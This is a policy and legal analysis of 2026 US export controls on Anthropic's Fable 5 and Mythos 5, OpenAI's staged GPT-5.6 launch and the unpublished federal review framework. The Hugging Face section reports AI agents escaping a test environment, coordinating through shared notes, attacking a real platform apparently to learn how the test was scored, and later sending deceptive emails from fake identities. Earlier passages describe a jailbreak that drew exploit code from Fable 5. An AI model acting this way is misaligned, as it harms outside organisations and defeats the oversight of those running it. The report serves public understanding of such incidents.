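Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests come from other companies' software or from autonomous agents, and that a customer's foreign employees may have initiated them. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of the affected customers, reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, switching the models off was the only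 safe choice that evening.

The shutdown cut off American customers, whom the order did not mention, and close allies. The UK AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models. The practical obstacle was real, since when the department later readmitted some American organisations, it had to exempt their foreign employees too. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) adds that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, because it showed every American customer what they had lost because of the order.

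### Why the department acted

Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. He gave no evidence for this in the letter. Officials, Anthropic and anonymous sources have since given accounts of the cause that only partly agree.

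Most accounts begin with Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays his account that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an official similarly said that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release.

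Anthropic considered the finding narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same night, said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence, and that the flaws were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models without a jailbreak. In Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

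If those tests are right, the export order kept foreigners from something they could already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting its position. The tests cover only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, and a more determined attacker might have got more. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, a gap in the safeguards could in principle give access to much more dangerous abilities. Officials who saw one gap within three days of the launch had some reason to worry about others. But the same worry applies to any strong model with imperfect safeguards, and Anthropic argued that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

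The two sides also disagree about how much warning the company had. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release, and that the administration contacted the company on the Friday of the letter. If so, Anthropic had at most a few hours to consider a request to pause. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) when officials first raised their concerns and whether they had sought a voluntary fix.

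The official who spoke to Axios gave another reason for the order, saying the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Better safeguards on Fable 5 would not have strengthened those defences. The controls lasted only two and a half weeks, which fits this explanation about as well as it fits a search for a technical fix.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that American officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern fits the letter's language about foreign military intelligence better than the jailbreak does. But it does not explain why the department also blocked Fable 5 and barred every other foreigner, when it could have asked Anthropic to drop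 one partner.

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, would not confirm to a House committee that Jassy had contacted the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Kessler said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has reported their view fairly, either the technical case for the order was weak or the order was based mainly on something else, such as who the partners were.

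Some observers suspected that the export order was retaliation against Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber skills. This does not prove a political motive, but because the department never published the test that Fable 5 had failed, it could not easily show that it would have treated a competitor the same way.

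### The terms on which access returned

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. It met officials almost every day, and on 15 June its technical staff went to the Commerce Department, where the National Cyber Director joined the talks. The company had good reason to settle quickly because it had recently filed for a stock-market listing and its newest products were offline.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which lists the approved organisations in an annex and allows the list to be changed "at any time". Fable 5 stayed blocked, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. The department knew exactly which organisations would use Mythos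 5, whereas anyone could have opened a Fable 5 account.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that he cited a new assessment of the risk that the models would be diverted. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity to it. The department may restore the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change". The detailed terms are secret, and the letter sets no criteria for restoring the controls and no appeal procedure.

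The only technical change Anthropic described was a new classifier, trained with the government's help. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also wrongly flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to reject many requests that were probably innocent, so ordinary programmers bore much of the burden of the settlement.

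Anthropic also published four promises. First, for models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give the government earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help the testers. Second, it would report serious jailbreaks quickly, share its intelligence about attackers before publishing it, and join the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. Third, it would set up teams and reserve computing power for joint research with the government. Fourth, it would work towards a voluntary "security and evaluation standard" for all frontier developers.

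Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave users abilities they could not get from existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to turn into an attack, and was easy to find. If the scale had existed in June, the two sides could at least have argued about the same measurements. Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. However, Anthropic would have been under scrutiny on a scale it had helped design.

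None of the published commitments mentions how Anthropic guards its weights. The phrases "security risks" and "security and evaluation standard" are broad enough to include weight security, and the undisclosed terms might cover it. But the measures Anthropic described concern jailbreaks, testing and misuse by customers, and the new classifier would not stop anyone from stealing the weights. This is odd because Lutnick justified the order by the danger of foreign military intelligence agencies, which are among the groups most likely to steal model weights.

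### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick cited legal powers under section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers under that Act. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used section 4817(b)(1) before.

Section 4817, as printed in the U.S. Code, requires the President to lead several agencies in identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The process must include a public comment period. The Commerce Secretary then controls exports of those technologies. The Secretary may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", which plainly describes an is-informed letter.

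The power in section 4817 applies to technology that the agencies have already identified, but Kessler told the House committee that the Anthropic order had gone through no interagency review. He said it needed none, because BIS can send is-informed letters without the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments. His answer covers letters in general, but doesn't establish whether anyone had identified these models as section 4817 requires. The Commerce Department could reply that an interim control is useless in an emergency if it has to wait for public comment. That is a sensible policy argument, but the statute's wording gives it limited support.

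Without going through that process, BIS can use section 744.22(b) to require a licence for "specific exports" of anything subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence user in certain countries will get it. These users are intelligence organisations within the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with countries under stricter embargoes.

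Lutnick used this power to restrict every foreigner in the world. The best argument for doing so is that a ban on Chinese users alone would be easy to evade, since a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a front company in Singapore. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by another law firm, Mayer Brown, accepts that public reports about the models' hacking skills gave the department a factual basis for its concern. But the firm knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. The regulation also requires BIS to start from a presumption that it will refuse applications. That presumption is reasonable when the applicant is a Russian spy agency, but it makes very little sense for applicants such as a hospital in Toronto.

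Both powers apply only to exports and similar transfers, so the dispute depends on what counts as an export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as sending or taking an item out of the United States. The definition also includes releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. If a company in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer in its office, the law treats the designs as exported to Canada.

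Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes on either in speech or writing. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access does not count as a release. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, design or code.

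BIS had also told companies for years that remote use of software was generally not an export of that software. BIS (2009) advised a company that renting out computing power over the internet was a service outside the regulations, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. According to DeButts (2014), BIS concluded in 2011 that foreign technicians' maintenance of a cloud provider's servers did not export the customers' files to them, although their access to other controlled technology might still need a licence.

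BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addressed the situation closest to a hosted model, in which customers abroad ran programs on an American server without downloading them. BIS found that this was not an export of software, because the users sent in their own data and got processed data back. These opinions were still on the agency's website in June 2026, and companies had widely relied on them.

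But they leave the department some room. BIS wrote in 2014 that there "may be export of technology in this context", even when there is no export of software. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An ordinary cloud program returns the user's own data in a new form, while a model can return information the user did not have, such as working instructions for attacking a particular system. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might qualify as technology. BIS also warned in 2009 that a service outside the regulations may still need a licence if the provider knows it will directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons.

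These arguments would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick signed. If a dangerous answer is the export, the department could forbid Anthropic to supply such answers to foreigners. Lutnick's letter instead applied to the models themselves, whatever a user asked, and it did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. To justify denying access to a foreigner who only wants help with a spreadsheet, the department would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to let any foreigner use the model. That argument depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

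The department might also argue that access to a model amounts to a transfer of it because of distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary programs. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. An expert can sometimes laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, but the rule on deemed exports expressly excludes object code. If handing over object code is not a deemed export despite that possibility, it is hard to see why chatting with a model should be one because distillation is possible.

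In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that current law does not allow this. The bill is fairly weak evidence about the older statute, because only one chamber has passed it and legislators sometimes spell out powers that an agency already has. But together with BIS's own opinions, it suggests that the department would have had difficulty winning a case over hosted access.

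### Why weights are on firmer ground

Copying a model's weights to a server in another country is much easier to classify as an export. It fits the first part of the definition, the sending of an item out of the United States, without stretching the word "release". Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for these powers because they are the technology itself.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also set a precedent for controlling weights by putting some of them on the control list, though the Trump administration later abandoned the rule. Even without a listing, BIS could use section 744.22(b), which covers any item subject to the regulations, listed or not. It would have to show that a particular transfer carried an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence. That would not be difficult for a copy of a frontier model's weights in a poorly guarded foreign data centre.

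The law is a little less certain for a foreign engineer who works with the weights in San Francisco. This is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. A developer could object that weights are more like object code, because a machine runs them and nobody can read them. Object code is exempt from the rule on deemed exports. The exemption would not help a developer that sent the weights abroad, because the definition of an export includes sending any kind of item abroad.

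A control on weights would have been easier to defend legally but would have had a much smaller effect. It would not have stopped any foreign customer from using Fable 5, because customers never receive the weights. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff and any servers outside the country. Rozenshtein warns that locking out foreign researchers could remove some of the people best able to fix the problem that worried the government, and could in the long run make it harder for American companies to recruit. Like the AI Diffusion Rule, a control on weights would also have set no security standard for copies kept in the United States.

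Lutnick's letter covered sending or taking the models out of the United States as well as giving foreigners access, so while it was in force Anthropic presumably could not have moved the weights to a foreign data centre without a licence. A narrower letter covering only copies of the weights would have been easier to defend in court, but it would have left the public service running, which officials wanted to stop.

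### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a small Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, brought the legal challenge. It sells lawyers drafting and case-management software built on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order would have excluded them even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality.

Legion sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, in a case to which Anthropic was not a party. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion argued that a company cannot recover the ground it loses while competitors use better models. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech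 sues US* (2026), Legion also argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act.

Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which American sanctions law exempts, broadly to protect free access to information. Section 4817 forbids the Commerce Secretary to control technology that falls under this exemption. Whether the exemption covers text that a machine writes on request is an open question, and a court ruling that it does would have limited the government's power over many other AI services.

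No court ruled on the question. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. That left BIS free to make the same claim about another model. A future challenger would face the same problem, because the department can withdraw a letter before a judge rules.

### A private letter or a published rule

The department could have publicly controlled a class of models. Section 744.22(b) allows BIS to announce a licence requirement in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, instead of writing to one company. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category on the export-control list, once officials have decided which technical features concern them.

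A published control would apply to every developer whose model had those features. Under such a rule, the department would have had to decide in June whether GPT-5.5 belonged in the same class as Fable 5, and Anthropic could have tested its model against the rule before launching it. Customers would have had some warning. In their letter, the House members asked for this kind of standard and asked whether the department had measured all models against it. Is-informed letters have often preceded public restrictions on chips, so a letter can lead to a published control.

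Publishing a rule also has drawbacks. The department can send a letter the day it learns of a danger, while a rule takes time to write and may describe the danger to the people it is meant to stop. The government had just chosen classified tests for its voluntary review scheme under Executive Order 14409 and would have been reluctant to publish the threshold. A public rule could use a cruder measure, such as training compute, but that might miss a dangerous model trained with little compute. Publishing a control on hosted access would make the control fairer but would not settle whether access is an export.

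Kessler showed little interest in writing such a rule when he appeared before the House committee in July. He expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases, but he called the executive order the current framework and said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary order. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure.

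## July and August 2026: staged releases and an unpublished review framework

On 26 June 2026, the day the Commerce Department let some American organisations use Claude Mythos 5 again, OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. The voluntary review scheme that President Trump had ordered at the start of the month was not due until 1 August, so officials and the company worked out terms for this one model as they went along.

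### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the export order against Anthropic. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

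GPT-5.6 came in three versions, called Sol, Terra and Luna, with Sol the strongest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, while generating about a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Cyber Critical", its safety framework's highest cyber threshold. One reason the company gave for a phased release was that benchmarks cannot capture every way someone might use a model.

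The preview also held back Terra, which OpenAI said performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. The public could already use GPT-5.5. Without a published threshold, outsiders could not tell whether officials objected to Terra or it was held back only because it was part of the same launch.

About 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and OpenAI did not name them. In a memo to staff, which The Information obtained, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". OpenAI's public statement said only that the organisations' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that it had merely sent officials a list. The memo is probably more accurate, since Altman had more reason to soften the arrangement in public than to exaggerate it to his own staff.

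OpenAI said it disliked the process and did not want it to become the default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems. It agreed to the process because it thought this was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had told the company it could go ahead. OpenAI released all three versions to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks but did not say what they were, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the delay made the model safer.

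A White House official disputed the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

### Gold Eagle and the choice of early users

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump's order had called for. The Treasury manages it, with help from CISA and the Pentagon. Companies and open-source projects report flaws that AI tools have found, and Gold Eagle checks them, ranks them by urgency and passes the details to whoever can fix them. It also tries to keep organisations from duplicating each other's scans. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that officials built the reporting platform with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute,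 and that searches for flaws would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank flaws using the government's existing resources, but it did not say how many had been fixed. Fixing flaws matters more than finding them because, according to an official who spoke to reporters, AI had already sharply increased the number being discovered.

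Three days after the launch, CNBC reported that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would also put the White House in charge of approving access to new models, citing a person familiar with the matter. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the story, also cites two people who said the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of their own early-access programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. One person said that future rollouts would need explicit government approval for each partner. The White House again replied that it does not approve releases and that companies' dealings with its experts are voluntary.

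The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* later reported that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists "now require government approval", although CNBC's source had described what would happen in future.

The claim that officials helped choose early users is well supported for GPT-5.6, because Altman's memo describes the same thing. The claim about Gold Eagle has much weaker support, because it rests on anonymous sourcing and neither the launch announcement nor CyberScoop's account of the officials' briefing mentions any power over who may use a model. Trump's order also covers the choice of trusted partners and the clearinghouse in separate sections. CNBC's source may have confused the two or known of a plan the White House never announced.

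### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day GPT-5.6 became publicly available, AI agents running on two OpenAI models began attacking Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

The agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in a closed environment. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that two OpenAI researchers speaking at the Black Hat security conference in August traced the behaviour to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time the notes became a kind of message board, where agents shared partial exploits and handed out work. METR, an independent evaluator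 that investigated the incident, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

The harm came from a developer's own use of models, at least one of them unreleased, and not from customer misuse or stolen weights. A review that begins 30 days before release would probably have missed a problem that had been growing since early May. The isolated network in the SL5 draft would have helped more, because it would have contained these agents, although it is meant mainly to prevent theft.

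Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic confirmed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems three times. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's service after Irregular, the testing firm, misconfigured a test and left the model with internet access.

During cyber tests in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails to software maintainers. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, and it has since begun building tighter network controls. Any agency that tests models with weakened safeguards takes the same risk, so the conditions in which it holds a model affect outside people and organisations as well as the developer's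 trade secrets.

### What is known of the August framework

A White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the agencies finished their framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, staff from those three companies, as well as Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms, reviewed the framework at the White House. They could not scan or photograph the document, so they have had to work partly from memory, Axios reported in September.

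The White House has not published the framework. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from Axios, which spoke to people briefed on the August meetings, with a smaller amount from Fortune's own sources. Many later summaries repeat the same few details.

The NSA's director still decides which models are covered, as Trump's order requires, but the framework adds a definition. Axios reported that it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. According to Axios and Nolan's source, the last two terms are not clearly defined. In September one person described the definition to Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". "National-security risks" could mean hacking alone, or it could include help with biological weapons, which the order's cyber tests would miss.

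Officials from several agencies share the review, which keeps the order's 30-day limit. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch instead of early versions. This lets testers examine something close to what the public will get, including the safeguards. But officials may not see a model until the developer's staff have been using it for months.

While the government reviews a model, it must keep the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who gains access. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during this period, but it is unclear whose employees. Nolan takes the phrase to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of its model, which earlier proposals mostly did not cover. The limit seems more likely to apply to people handling the copy under review,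 because the order asked the agencies for rules on the government's access, including protection against insiders, and Axios mentioned the limit alongside the storage rules. On either reading, no published account describes a security standard for the copies that a developer keeps on its own servers.

Unlike the tests, the framework is not classified, but an official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The list of trusted partners is also secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) also reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. Conner (2026) still considered this question unresolved in October, in *The Many Open Questions*.

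Defenders of the secrecy told the Daily Signal that the document concerned national security and was still changing. National security is a good reason to hide the tests, but a poor reason to hide how a company applies for review or who makes the decision. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made the same distinction. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the text, arguing that final agency decisions are "textbook public records".

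Axios found in September that the framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release, although the agencies finished the framework only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. State laws did not cover the attack either, according to Axios. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research institute LawAI said that voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient, and called for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how developers use models internally.

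### The dispute over de facto licensing

Critics call the arrangement de facto licensing, meaning a nominally voluntary scheme that developers cannot in practice refuse. Dean Ball, who had helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, made this argument as early as the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, writing in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that Trump's order had created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, similarly described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS, and blamed officials for not hiring the necessary experts in advance.

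In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball also argued that every week of delay matters because developers make their money in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts three months, the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 took up about a seventh of it. Ball added that nobody would build $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. He had an interest in the question, since he was moving to OpenAI at around that time to build a policy team (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). But he had made the prediction when Trump signed the order, before officials had restricted either company's model.

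Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, is more concerned about abuse of power. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together the steps let the President decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Conner treats the export order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI gave up its planned open launch.

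Conner argues that because the process is secret, a president could let one political party use a new model before an election and keep it from the other. He says a president could also delay a company's model while approving a competitor's, or demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release. Conner cites no evidence that any of this has happened. He also accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Several later bills included parts of this proposal.

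The administration says the scheme is voluntary. It points to the clause against mandatory licensing in Trump's order, and OpenAI described the preview as a response to a request. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without statutory authority, and expected courts to stop any attempt. This offers some protection against a formal rule but little against an informal request, because a company that agrees to a request has no government decision to challenge in court.

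Whether a request is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses. The only reported refusal so far is Anthropic's. According to David Sacks, whose account is disputed, it led to the June export order. Because Sacks is an ally of the administration, his account supports the critics, as does Jeffrey Kessler's July warning to developers about the export-control bureau's "tools". The critics who call the arrangement "licensing" therefore seem right about the strongest closed models. It may even be worse for developers than licensing, since someone who applies for a licence usually knows the criteria and can appeal.

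Another worry is that companies will learn to keep quiet about dangers. Theresa Payton, White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told the Daily Signal that nobody really understands what will put a model "in the penalty box". But developers can see that Anthropic publicised Mythos Preview's hacking skills, and that officials restricted GPT-5.6 after OpenAI showed them what it could do. A company could avoid this attention by testing less thoroughly or describing the results more vaguely.

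Companies also have some incentive to disclose a model's dangers. OpenAI consulted officials before launch and waited 13 days for a public release, whereas Anthropic had to switch off products that customers were already using. Companies also like to advertise what their models can do. The government's own tests could catch a developer that understates the danger, but only if the developer submits the model. Officials could reduce the incentive to understate it by publishing what a company has to do after a bad result, so that reporting one would not mean an open-ended delay.

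### Why the framework leaves out open-weight models

The framework excludes open-weight models, and Axios reported that it expressly places no restrictions on them after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) gives the usual explanation that the scheme depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that have little reason to care about it. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy called the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and said it was never going to be the right tool for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen.

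This explains the Chinese models well but not the American ones. Nvidia publishes open-weight models, has good reason to want the government's goodwill, and sent staff to the August meetings. It could submit a model for review before publishing the weights. Such a review would be more useful than a review of a hosted model, because publishing weights is irreversible.

Politics may also help explain why the framework excludes open-weight models. In July the administration was defending open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of distilling American ones, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, met Trump and Lutnick the week before the framework was presented, but there is no public evidence that he asked for the exclusion. Officials told companies on 4 August that they might add open-weight models later.

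Critics disagree about who gains from the exclusion. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that it could help Chinese open-source companies. Some smaller developers instead fear that customers may prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval, Nolan reports. Both could happen in different markets, since a bank may want a model that officials have tested and a start-up may want the cheapest good one.

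Kimi K3 came out on 17 July and had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to CNBC. Sacks called it "concerning" and warned that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". Holding back an American model is supposed to give defenders time, but a rival this close leaves them very little.

In a July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei instead proposed mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models because it would mainly stop legitimate American businesses, which are not the likely attackers, from using them. Anthropic sells closed models, so stricter treatment of open ones would help it commercially. Still, applying the same test to both seems fairer than exempting the kind of model that is hardest to fix after release. Amodei acknowledged that the testing would have to be global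 to work, which would require China's agreement.

### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. The first claim is hard to dispute, because a licence requirement cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. The second depends on finding something that is still scarce after the weights are public.

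Computer chips are the most obvious candidate. Amodei argues that Chinese companies cannot build models stronger than America's without American chips, and that stopping sales and smuggling would also slow the release of dangerous open-weight models. Kimi K3 is a difficulty for this argument, because Moonshot nearly caught up despite chip controls. Amodei responds that smuggling and distillation let Chinese developers get around the controls. Just Security argued in August that export controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI once open-weight models and the skills to adapt them have spread around the world. Chip controls also mostly affect future models, since a criminal gang can rent the hardware to run a model that is already on the internet.

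The Commerce Department also considered adding the Chinese companies that publish the models to the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to those companies without a licence. That might hurt Moonshot's business, but anyone could still download Kimi K3 from a server outside the United States.

The department could instead regulate downloads of American models. Just Security objects that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would destroy open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. One leaked copy would also defeat the system.

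Khawam's argument is therefore right in general, but it provides little reassurance about models that are already public. Chip controls can slow the development of their successors, and control over an American model is strongest just before publication, while the developer still holds the only copies. Using control at that point would be a decision about release, which the August framework could have covered with the same 30-day review it offers for closed models.

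## Governments outside the United States, April to December 2026

The US government could pressure Anthropic and OpenAI because both are American companies. Other governments had fewer ways to deal with a dangerous American model. They could ask the developer for access, so that their experts could test the model or use it to find flaws in their country's software. They could also ask for information about the model and the flaws it had found. A government with suitable laws could restrict the model in its own market or fine the developer.

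Banning a model in one country does little to stop attacks from abroad. If Germany banned a model that was good at hacking, a criminal elsewhere could still use it against a German hospital, and the hospital could no longer use it to find its own security flaws first. Preventing the theft of model weights is even harder for a foreign government, because its inspectors have no authority over servers in the United States. Most governments therefore asked for access or information, and from August the EU could also legally demand them.

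### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute was in the best position because it already worked closely with developers. It tested Anthropic's Mythos series and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI safety institute*. Its published results on Mythos Preview gave other governments evidence they could not easily have gathered themselves.

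*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) attributes the British institute's success partly to its access to computing power and its freedom in hiring. The British institute has £66 million a year and pays better than the rest of the civil service. It has no regulatory role, which probably makes companies more willing to share unreleased models but also means it cannot require them to. The British government's 2025 memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI are not legally binding. The paper cites recent reports that the institute has had trouble getting models before release.

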